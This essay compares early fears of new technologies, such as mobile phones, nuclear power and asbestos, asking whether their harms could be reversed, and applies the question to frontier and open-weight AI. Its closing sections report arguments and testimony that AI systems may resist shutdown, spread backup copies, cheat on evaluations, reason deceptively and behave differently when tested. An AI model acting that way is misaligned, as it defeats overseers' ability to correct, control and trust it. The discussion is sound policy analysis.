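# Early Fears of New Technologies and Whether the Harm Can Be Undone

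## What it means for a fear or a harm to be reversible

When mobile phones spread in the 1990s, some scientists and many users feared that radio waves from the handset would cause brain tumours. Phones are now commonplace, but in 2013 Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* still listed the question under "the jury is still out". Most expert reviews had concluded that phones were probably harmless when used for less than ten years, and many of those reviews advised caution about longer use.

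An early fear is a claim, from the public or from experts, that a technology not yet in wide use will do harm. People arguing about what such fears teach tend to confuse four questions: whether the fear fades as people get used to the technology, whether it was mistaken, whether a society can withdraw the technology (that is, end its use), and whether anyone can repair the harm already done. A survey can settle whether a fear has faded, but epidemiologists and engineers have to judge whether it was mistaken. Withdrawal depends on law, money and the available substitutes, and repair depends on the damage. An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

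Public fear of a way of generating electricity can be out of proportion to the harm it does. Nuclear power is still sharply controversial. Its worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives a projection of about 4,000 more deaths from cancer. The same article puts deaths from respiratory illness due to coal-fired power stations at 13,200 in 2010 in the United States alone. Yet few people fear a coal plant as much as a reactor. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a general explanation, which is that unfamiliar risks cause far more concern than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are statistically larger. If he is right, people will fear a technology less as they get used to it, even if it remains just as dangerous.

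The response to a mistaken fear can also cause harm that nobody can repair. In 1976 the United States government took measures against a swine flu outbreak that turned out to be less dangerous than it had suspected, and those measures caused some deaths. In other cases the fear is justified, but people keep the technology. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean up the exhaust, and they then reduced the harm a good deal without giving up the car.

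Asbestos was the opposite case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, by the time researchers had established its connection with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. A government that bans asbestos stops new exposure, but it cannot heal the lungs of people who worked with it for thirty years. Everyone else may reasonably stop worrying while those people continue to fall ill.

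A product can also become harder to withdraw once people stop fearing it. They come to depend on it in their work and habits, and firms invest expecting them to keep using it. This process is called entrenchment. A country could have given up mobile phones in 1995 with little disruption, but if researchers found firm evidence tomorrow that the phones cause tumours, it would have to rebuild much of its banking, transport and emergency services before giving them up.

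### Degrees of reversibility

In one sense nothing is reversible, because time runs one way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a couple who go to Greece in July and cannot afterwards have spent that July elsewhere. This sense covers holidays as well as extinctions, so it is too broad to be useful, and writers have narrowed it in different ways. Neil Manson's *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. In the economic sense, an irreversible investment is a sunk cost, money that the investor cannot get back. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found 91 scientific papers that made substantive use of the terms, and about three-quarters of them gave no definition.

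A harm from technology can usefully be called reversible if people can stop it and repair it at acceptable cost and within a useful time. Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree that depends on cost, time and how complete the repair is.

Sunstein suggests that it is usually more sensible to ask what it would take to reverse an effect than whether anyone can. Owners can return developed land to something like its earlier state, and foresters can restore lost forests, but the cost is sometimes prohibitive.

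Whether a harm is reversible depends partly on how long the repair takes, since a repair that comes after everyone concerned has died does not help them. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so their effects are permanent for practical purposes even though the gases eventually go. Buhr and colleagues call this kind of irreversibility relative, because it depends on the timescale people care about. They contrast it with the categorical kind, such as extinction, which no amount of time can undo. Two influential climate studies in their sample used a "political" horizon of under a hundred years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000, and a change that counts as irreversible on the shorter horizon may not on the longer. Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, applies the relative sense to AI, calling a harm "effectively irreversible" when nobody can restore "functional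 equivalence" within a period that matters for government. On this account, a repair has to make the world work as well as before, though not exactly as it was, and soon enough for policy to make a difference.

Completeness is the hardest of these to measure. Some losses are irreparable because nothing can restore the earlier state, and others because, as Sunstein (2018) writes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, what can be done "is not enough". Compensation often makes this difference hard to see. A court may justly award money to the family of someone killed by a product, but the money does not repair the loss. Sunstein similarly argues that people who mourn a lost species mean that it was unique, and that no amount of money is the same kind of thing.

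The three measures can conflict. A polluted aquifer might clear by itself in a century at no cost, or in ten years at ruinous expense, so the harm has no single place on a scale. "Acceptable" and "useful" are also judgements, and the people who pay for a repair may well disagree about them with the people who wait for it. Whether a harm is reversible is also separate from how large it is. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein observes, but it calls for no special precautions.

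### The Collingridge dilemma

A technology becomes harder to change over its life, as people learn more about it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In a technology's early stages, when society could control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes a shorter version, that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that once the need is plain, change has become expensive and difficult.

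The harms of a young technology are hard to foresee because it is still changing and many of its effects appear only when large numbers of people use it in earnest. That widespread use is also largely what entrenches the technology, because users and the firms that supply them then have an interest in keeping it.

The dilemma describes a tendency with many exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to four decades in which industrial democracies brought many environmental and safety hazards under control. They often succeeded because a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. Regulators who understand what a pollutant does can predict its effects even when a new process emits it. Control has been less successful where the mechanism of harm was new, where the danger depended on how people and governments would respond, or where the technology was a broad and ill-defined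 capability. Even the successes usually came late, and late control is enough only if nature can recover from the damage and no sudden collapse happens first. Collingridge did not think his dilemma was insurmountable, and he advised societies to keep their options open.

### Precaution and two ways of being wrong

Many lawyers and environmentalists have argued that governments should be able to act against a possible harm before it is proved, because proof tends to arrive when change is already difficult. The precautionary principle is the family of rules that permit or require such action when the possible harm is serious. These rules vary greatly in strength.

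The standard weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out one excuse for inaction and leaves the rest of the decision open. It also makes irreversibility a sufficient trigger even when the damage isn't serious, which is awkward because irreversible changes can be minor, as with the removal of a wisdom tooth.

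The strong form of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 meeting of around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread. The participants called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. The threat does not have to be serious or irreversible. Sunstein considers the weak form unobjectionable but calls the strong form paralysing, because almost every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk. For example, a country that forbids nuclear power on precautionary grounds will probably burn more coal. Defenders answer part of this criticism by saying that the proponent has to show safety only up to an agreed threshold, not with absolute certainty.

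Authorities can make two kinds of mistake, whatever rule they follow. Hansen and Tickner, writing for the European Environment Agency, define a regulatory false positive as a case where authorities acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose that risk. They take the phrase from a scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses, on which high confidence begins at 67 per cent. A regulatory false negative is a case where authorities did not act despite early warnings of a real harm.

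These strict definitions exclude many past scares. Researchers once linked coffee with pancreatic cancer, but no authority acted on the alarm, so Hansen and Tickner do not count it as a regulatory false positive. Mobile phones did not qualify in 2013 because the evidence of safety was not strong enough. Counting every scare that came to nothing would give far more false alarms in the same record. The definitions also count every error equally, whether it is a ban that officials lift after five years or a poison that stays in the soil for two hundred.

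### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions. As AI improves, a model at the frontier this year may be unremarkable two years later.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" close to Collingridge's. Capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed, and those who act too soon may entrench rules that do not work. The second danger adds to Collingridge's account by showing that regulations, as well as technologies, can become hard to change.

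How far anyone can withdraw a model depends heavily on how its developer released it. A model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, define an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. Anyone who has a copy can run it on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. The developer cannot recall the copies, and a repair reaches only those who choose to install it. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, repair a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer who keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but cannot undo that release.

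Open release does have an advantage on the other side of Collingridge's dilemma. Outside researchers can examine the weights and check the developer's claims about them, so society may learn about a model's faults sooner, but the developer loses the power to correct them everywhere. A developer that hosts its model keeps that power, though only over the model. If criminals have used a hosted model to defraud someone, switching it off does not return the money. Hosted models can also become entrenched. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a developer that can switch off a popular model in an afternoon may still find that its customers cannot manage without it.

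People draw three different lessons from early fears of new technologies. Some believe these fears are usually overstated, and that a society does better to let people use a technology and correct its faults as they appear. Others, including contributors to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, think authorities should act on credible warnings before a technology spreads. A third group thinks the degree of caution should depend on whether anyone could later undo the choice.

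## The view that early fears usually prove overstated

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley who died in 1993, gave the fullest defence of the idea that people exaggerate the dangers of new technologies. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer turned this idea into a rule for governments in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation, studied who resists new technologies and why. The best-known application to AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

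People who hold this view argue that new things attract more fear than their dangers warrant. Most of the feared harms never arrive or turn out to be manageable. Societies learn to handle a technology by using it, and while they hold back, some people die or stay poor because they lack it, though nobody counts them. They conclude that governments should deal with harms as they appear and, with few exceptions, leave people free to try new things. The argument can still hold if some fears are justified, provided that excessive caution does more harm in total than excessive haste and that a society can recover from its hasty mistakes.

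### Who is afraid, and why

In the 1970s Americans became more afraid of many different dangers at about the same time. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written just after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) thought it unlikely that the real dangers had all risen so quickly, so he looked for the cause mainly in the people who were afraid. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, cites surveys in which people's political leanings and trust in institutions affected how dangerous they thought a technology was more than their knowledge of its hazards did. This was true even of experts in risk.

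Juma paid more attention to interests. He argued that people resist a technology mainly because they expect to lose something, such as income or a way of life, and that they often present this worry as a concern for public safety. In the late nineteenth century, American dairy farmers attacked margarine as unwholesome and won taxes on it and laws against colouring it yellow.

But the motive behind a warning does not show whether the warning is true. Dairy farmers would have had the same reason to complain if margarine had been poisonous. Political leanings can also explain optimism, since the Wildavskys themselves describe competitive individualists as people who see risk as opportunity. The owners of an established technology also have a strong interest in denying its dangers. A follower of Juma can reply that motives still matter when there is little evidence, because officials then have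 to decide how far to trust the people warning them.

Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies that sell it. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, points out in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that alarm over a powerful model gave its developer, Anthropic, free publicity as the company prepared to go public.

### The record of past harms

The annual death rate in the United States fell from about 1,620 per 100,000 people at the start of the twentieth century to 840 in 2003, while cars, industrial chemicals and nuclear power came into common use. Wildavsky and Wildavsky take this as evidence that modern technology makes people safer on the whole. Deaths from cancer rose from 68 to 191 per 100,000, but they attribute the increase largely to people living long enough to get it.

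People who hold this view also think regulators exaggerate small risks by assuming that harm is proportional to dose. Two gallons of strong spirits, or 256 ounces, would kill most people who drank it in an hour. If harm were strictly proportional, then among 256 people who drank one ounce each, about one would die. In fact, an ounce would be very unlikely to kill any of them. This is a good argument against assuming proportional harm for every substance, but researchers still have to find out for each one whether a safe dose exists.

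A falling death rate is weak evidence that the fears were overstated, because fear leads people to take precautions that prevent some harms, and this may be one reason the rate fell. The Wildavskys attribute the fall mostly to wealth. The former communist countries of Europe used two to four times as much energy and material as capitalist ones to produce the same output, and they were far more polluted. But voters in the rich democracies could also demand environmental laws, so this comparison does not separate the effects of wealth and regulation. Counts of individual false alarms come closer to testing whether early fears are usually overstated.

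### Learning from mistakes

Wildavsky's central claim was that "without error there is no learning". The first models of anything are rarely reliable. Pioneers suffer the early mistakes and pass on better versions to later users, who share the burden of finding the remaining faults. If a government demands proof of safety in advance, engineers run fewer trials and find fewer faults, so the technology stays more dangerous than it needs to be. Wildavsky was certain that the steam engine would have failed such a test.

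Wildavsky contrasted two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means preventing harms, which works only if the authorities know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience means recovering from harms and learning from them. It takes less foresight, but it requires wealth, knowledge and organisations that can act quickly. He feared that too much anticipation would use up these resources. He also thought it would concentrate risk, because small firms cannot afford to guard against every conceivable harm, so large organisations take over. Large organisations tend to respond in the same way, so an unforeseen failure can affect everyone at once.

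Thierer uses similar reasoning to argue that governments should let people experiment with new technologies unless opponents make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He would leave other problems for courts and regulators to deal with later, using liability and consumer protection law.

Learning from mistakes works only if a society survives them, notices them, and can still correct them. Many mistakes meet these conditions. When a boiler explodes in a factory, the cause is usually plain, and other owners can fit better valves. But diseases caused by asbestos appeared decades after exposure, so builders kept using it for years before anyone could learn from the harm.

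Wildavsky accepted part of this objection. He wrote in 1979 that a society relying on resilience should still guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils. He would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry, because he wanted a variety of sources in case one failed. Wildavsky and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover if confidence fell so low, or the world seemed so precarious, that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. The publisher's abstract of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* likewise describes resilience as usually better but some large-scale harms as worth preventing.

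The remaining dispute is about how to recognise the exceptions in time. Wildavsky pointed out that possible evils are endless compared with those that have occurred, and that nobody can guard against them all. He also criticised people who assess a risk and then add a margin for prudence, since a proper assessment already gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. These are good replies to someone who merely imagines a disaster, but they are much weaker against someone who can explain how a particular mistake would become permanent, for instance because nobody could recall the product. In that case, a government that waits for the harm to appear can no longer prevent it.

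### What delay costs

Journalists can name the victims of a dangerous product, but when a government delays a useful one, hardly anyone learns whom it would have saved. A rule can also do harm by making people poorer. Wildavsky and Wildavsky quote an estimate by the lawyer Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man working in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, Wildavsky therefore proposed that safety rules must, at a minimum, save more people than they kill.

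Kaplan makes the same argument about self-driving cars. More than a million people die on the world's roads each year, and he believes that AI drivers could reduce the economic and social toll by 80 to 90 per cent. If deaths fell in the same proportion, at least 800,000 more people would die for every year that replacing human drivers was delayed.

That figure counts against a safety rule only if the rule causes the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, largely because developers could not safely expand their road tests any faster. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did better than its more aggressive rivals. One of them, Cruise, fell behind partly because regulators revoked its licence. Waymo's success does support trial and error, since it learned by driving on real roads, but it took small steps and regulators could have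 stopped it at any point.

People lose more from a longer delay, and some people want a very long one. Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that many years of slowdown would be necessary to make the risk from AI very small. People could keep using existing models during that time, but they would have to wait for any discoveries that stronger models might have made.

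Whether delay is worth it depends on how likely the feared catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a sound way to estimate that for AI, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. If they are right, nobody can apply Wildavsky's test to the largest risks, because neither supporters nor opponents of delay can show whether it would prevent more deaths than it would cause.

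### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because firms have to build products from new methods and organisations have to change how they work. Electric motors did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

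"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread even more slowly where errors could do serious harm. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, appeared accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In testing, it had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals careful, and slow adoption gives people time to find faults before they depend on the technology.

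The journalist Derek Thompson discussed the essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted its account of jobs but thought that AI's dangers were abnormal and called for extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight Institute. They wrote that slow diffusion gives no protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

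Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend resilience. They recall that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software firms responded with faster repairs, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. They want the same effort for schools, hospitals and power grids. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, because the know-how is already widespread and rivals can catch up within months. Such policies would also leave many services dependent on the same few models, so a flaw in one model could affect many services at once.

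The internet is an encouraging precedent largely because the damage could be repaired. Owners could restore a website within days, but a government could not recall an engineered virus that had begun to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can control some of these now, for example by screening synthetic biology orders. That is sensible, but it is what Wildavsky calls anticipation, applied to laboratory suppliers instead of AI developers. Resilience also takes work that governments may not do. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the United States has done little of it so far, which they blame on the federal government's difficulty with ordinary policymaking.

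They also conceded in 2025 that encouraging competition and open models, which would help if AI is normal, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They therefore advised governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity. His example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still.

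In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling the pace is not yet a discontinuity, and Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that faster research need not mean faster adoption. But the faster pace does give defenders less time to prepare for each new capability. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes the more basic objection that AI may be unlike earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual at first.

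Both alarm about AI and impatience with that alarm grew in September 2026. In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, Michael Lind (2026) argued that existing laws, with some modifications, are adequate for any threat from AI. He sees AI as a set of tools with different uses in medicine, commerce, defence and other fields, rather than as a single thing to regulate. His position is close to Thierer's and has the same weakness. Courts mostly act after the damage is done, and the defendant may be unable to pay for it.

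### Holding open models back

Ben Brooks applied the case against precaution to open-weight models in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). OpenAI had just released an open model, GPT-OSS, two days before its stronger closed model, GPT-5. Meta had delayed its largest open model and was citing safety concerns as a reason to keep its most capable ones closed. Brooks thought that if companies routinely kept their best models closed, everyone else would have to rent the best AI from a few of them, without being able to inspect it, adapt it or keep their data away from its developer. By then developers had shared 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models alone. He wanted governments to permit powerful open models by default, and to restrict one only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure could reduce.

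Brooks acknowledges that open models "may be impossible to withdraw from circulation", and that a frontier model may carry unfamiliar risks. Strong evidence about such a model is likely to come from its use, by which time it will be too late to keep the model closed.

His own assessment, from 2025, was that the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage. In 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos found more than 10,000 severe software flaws within hours. Kaplan suspects that many of these are the same bugs counted several times, and he expects that the model could repair them almost as quickly as it found them. But someone has to install the repairs, and a small hospital may take much longer to do that than an attacker takes to find the flaw.

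Brooks answers that others besides the developer can prevent misuse. Banks can block payments, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control who gets their products, whichever model a criminal has used. He would also accept, if necessary, a rule that frontier developers must obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and record the reasons for their decision. An evaluation before release could still lead a developer to keep the weights private.

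## The view that society should act on warnings before a technology spreads

For most of the twentieth century, British officials demanded evidence against asbestos about as strong as Brooks demands against open models. By the time the government banned asbestos, it was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom. The European Environment Agency, which informs EU policymakers, included asbestos in the first of its two *Late lessons from early warnings* reports, published in 2001 and 2013.

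The European Environment Agency wanted to know whether governments could have acted sooner on what people knew at the time. Its first report covered fourteen well-known hazards. As its *Introduction* explains, the agency asked each chapter's author when the first credible scientific warning came, what the authorities and others did about it, what the consequences of their action or inaction were, and what future governments could learn. In many of these cases, the warning came decades before effective action.

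### A hundred years of warnings about asbestos

Large-scale mining of asbestos began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles were jagged like glass under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that officials ignored her report, though nobody had refuted it. In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs. The man said that ten people had worked in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906. The inquiry did not check the man's story or have the surviving workers examined, and it did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

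In 1917 British factory officials decided that they had too little evidence to do more about asbestos, yet by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The first proper health survey, in 1930, found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of people who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more. Britain responded with rules on dust in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought just two prosecutions under them before 1969. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Five years later, researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that can result from a few months of exposure. Britain and the European Union adopted full bans only in 1998 and 1999.

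A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that if the Dutch government had banned asbestos in 1965, when most experts accepted the evidence on mesothelioma, instead of in 1993, it would have prevented about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 cases. The estimate leaves out the 67 years of delay between Deane's report and 1965.

Asbestos was one of four dusty trades that Deane singled out that year, and an official reading her report at the time could not have known how badly this one would turn out. But he had options short of a ban. He could have sent someone to find out whether the nine workers had really died, and he could have made the factories fit extractor fans. Neither step would have cost much if Deane had been wrong.

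### Why officials waited

Murray himself told the 1906 inquiry that the disease was less likely to occur in future, because he had heard that factories were now taking trouble to keep the dust down. Others repeated this argument for the rest of the century. It was hard to refute because asbestos diseases take between 10 and 40 years to appear. By the time researchers had shown that the dust levels of the 1930s were dangerous, factory owners could reply that levels had since fallen, and nobody could prove the new levels dangerous for another 20 years or more. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". In the meantime, people took the lack of evidence against the new conditions as evidence that they were safe.

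Workers made a similar mistake. In the 1980s some of them told Gee, then a trade union safety adviser, about retired colleagues who had spent decades in the factory and still came to the annual pensioners' party. Their examples left out colleagues who had died of asbestos diseases. Turner Brothers, the largest British employer in this case, had carried out three investigations and found no sign of lung cancer among its workers. But its company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". The firm then asked Doll to investigate, and when he found the tenfold risk, its directors tried to stop him publishing it.

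Other industries did much the same. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes how makers of tobacco, leaded petrol, beryllium and other products went about "manufacturing doubt". Scientists never know everything about a hazard, so a company can pay for research that emphasises what is still unknown and then ask regulators to wait for certainty. In virtually all the cases in both reports, firms expected to make more money by carrying on, largely because other people would bear the cost of the harm. Governments have also been slow to look for evidence. Over two decades, the European Union spent only about 3 per cent of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying their possible hazards.

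Authorities did sometimes act quickly. They acted on the hormone drug DES, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP after four to seven cases of a very rare cancer or of damaged sperm. Doctors notice a cluster of rare illnesses, but smoking was making lung cancer common, so the share due to asbestos was much harder to see.

The two reports are much better evidence about how governments miss real dangers than about how often warnings are right. The agency chose its 2001 cases from hazards already known to be real, and most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Greenberg, for example, had helped to set up Britain's first register of mesothelioma cases. For the 2013 report, however, the agency commissioned a review of 88 alleged false alarms, which confirmed only four as false.

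### Whether a precaution can be cancelled

The European Environment Agency accepts that acting earlier will mean more false alarms, but it thinks they are worth accepting when the harm could be permanent, as with the loss of species or persistent chemical contamination. Its paper *In conclusion* describes a hypothetical government that restricts a technology on an early warning while funding more research. If the research shows that the warning was wrong, the government lifts the restriction, and people have gone without the technology's benefits for a few years. If the government does nothing and the warning was right, it finds out only after lasting damage.

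The physician John Snow's advice during the London cholera outbreak of 1854 is a clear example. Snow told the authorities to take the handle off a water pump in Broad Street because he believed its water was spreading the disease. Most experts thought cholera travelled through the air, and the Royal College of Physicians had called his theory "untenable". If he had been wrong, the residents would have had to fetch water elsewhere until the authorities put the handle back.

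A restriction on a whole technology is harder to reverse than that. The Delaney Clause, an American ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals, lasted from 1957 to 1996 by the agency's dating. Firms that have built a business on the permitted substitute will want a ban to continue, even if the original reason for it has gone. Governments can also drop a rule for reasons unconnected with the risk. In November 2025 Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer, told Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that the European Union was already proposing to delay and simplify its AI Act, which had come into force only the year before. The aim was to reduce the burden on business, and nobody had shown that the risks were a false alarm.

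The agency's argument also depends on researchers being able to find out whether a technology is safe while hardly anyone is using it. This is possible for some technologies. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, recalls that in the 1970s biologists voluntarily paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the research, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous experiments. Official American guidelines followed in 1976, and decades of work under such controls produced no documented harm to public health. The scientists who had called the pause had good reason to end it, because they wanted to get back to work. But if a harm appears only after thousands of people have been exposed for twenty years, laboratory work may never show that a technology is safe, and a government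 that has kept it off the market may never have grounds to allow it. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* acknowledge that too much precaution can lead to "lost lines of scientific inquiry".

Some losses from delay are permanent too, such as the road deaths that Kaplan thinks self-driving cars could prevent. Asbestos also had life-saving uses. In 1919 one writer claimed that asbestos fireproofing could have prevented 95 per cent of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s, or about 2,100. Researchers expected asbestos to cause far more deaths in western Europe, between 250,000 and 400,000 over the 35 years from about 2000, but nobody could have made that comparison in 1900.

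A delay stops causing deaths soon after the government ends it, because people can start using the technology, but asbestos goes on killing people for 40 years after a ban. The case for acting early is therefore strongest where harm would keep building up after everyone had agreed to stop.

### The question in Ottawa

Malo Bourgon testified alongside Guilmain at the Canadian hearing on 26 November 2025. He is chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned for years about AI more capable than people. Bourgon wanted countries to agree to stop the race towards AI that exceeds humans at every mental task, while keeping chatbots, self-driving cars and drug-discovery tools.

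Mr Hardy, a member of the committee, told the witnesses that scientists had once said a person travelling in a car at 100 kilometres an hour would die, and that in the 2000s many people had thought the internet would end work. He asked what was so different now, and why Parliament had to legislate as quickly as possible.

Guilmain, who answered first, said he could not define superintelligence and questioned whether a government should place a moratorium on something it could not define. He would rather deal with existing AI systems, especially in fields such as biometrics, employment and justice.

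Bourgon agreed with Hardy that many of the people who warned about earlier general-purpose technologies had been wrong about their effects, but he said that some had been right. Nuclear weapons turned out to be real and catastrophic, and governments treat them very differently from the internet. He argued that advanced AI is "different in kind", because a system that could do the sort of thinking people do "could automate the process of automation". A loom replaces weavers, but people still have to design the next loom, while the machine Bourgon described could do the designing as well.

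Bourgon is right that some past warnings were correct, but neither Hardy's examples nor nuclear weapons can settle whether this one is. Hardy's first example still helps Bourgon's case. A volunteer could have tested whether people can survive at 100 kilometres an hour by driving a little faster each day. At worst, one person would have died and everyone else would have known to slow down. Bourgon's colleagues fear that nobody could test the most capable AI this way.

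### No second attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI, the default outcome is that people lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Their claim covers AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted from the book by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website.

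The argument starts from how developers make modern AI models. They train a very large network by trial and error until it performs well, rather than writing it line by line, and they have little insight into how it does so. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, calls the technology "more akin to something grown than something made". Developers therefore cannot simply look inside a model to check what its goals are.

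Bourgon told the committee that an AI system is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, if it keeps running, gains resources and prevents anyone from changing the goal. A capable enough system might therefore resist being switched off even if nobody trained it to value its own survival. Abiri, a law professor, adds that such a system might protect itself by spreading backup copies, and that its developer could then neither recall nor repair it. He concludes that there are "no second chances" with artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that matches or exceeds people at planning, reasoning and acting on its own.

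Current models provide some evidence for the early steps. Bourgon told the committee that they cheat on evaluations and that their written reasoning shows growing signs of attempted deception, which he called "concerning, but not catastrophic" at current levels of capability. This behaviour suggests that a model can acquire aims its developers did not want, but it does not show that a model could defeat all their efforts to correct it.

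Developers could try to learn from weaker systems first, for example by tricking a model into believing that it has a real chance to take over and seeing what it does. *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the objection that this works only if the researchers' theory of how the model thinks is correct, and nobody can test that theory until a model really has the chance. By then the model may think quite differently, or may have built a successor that does. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, as Bourgon pointed out, so their good behaviour in a test is less reassuring than it used to be. Asbestos manufacturers could truthfully say that their factories were getting less dusty, but AI models are becoming more capable, so the safety record of last year's model may make this year's look safer than it is.

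The argument is weaker if AI gains these abilities gradually, because developers might then learn from a system that tried to escape their control, failed, and did only limited damage. Guilmain told the committee that superintelligence would not arrive overnight. But gradual progress helps only if people notice the failed attempts and if what they learn from one system still applies to the next.

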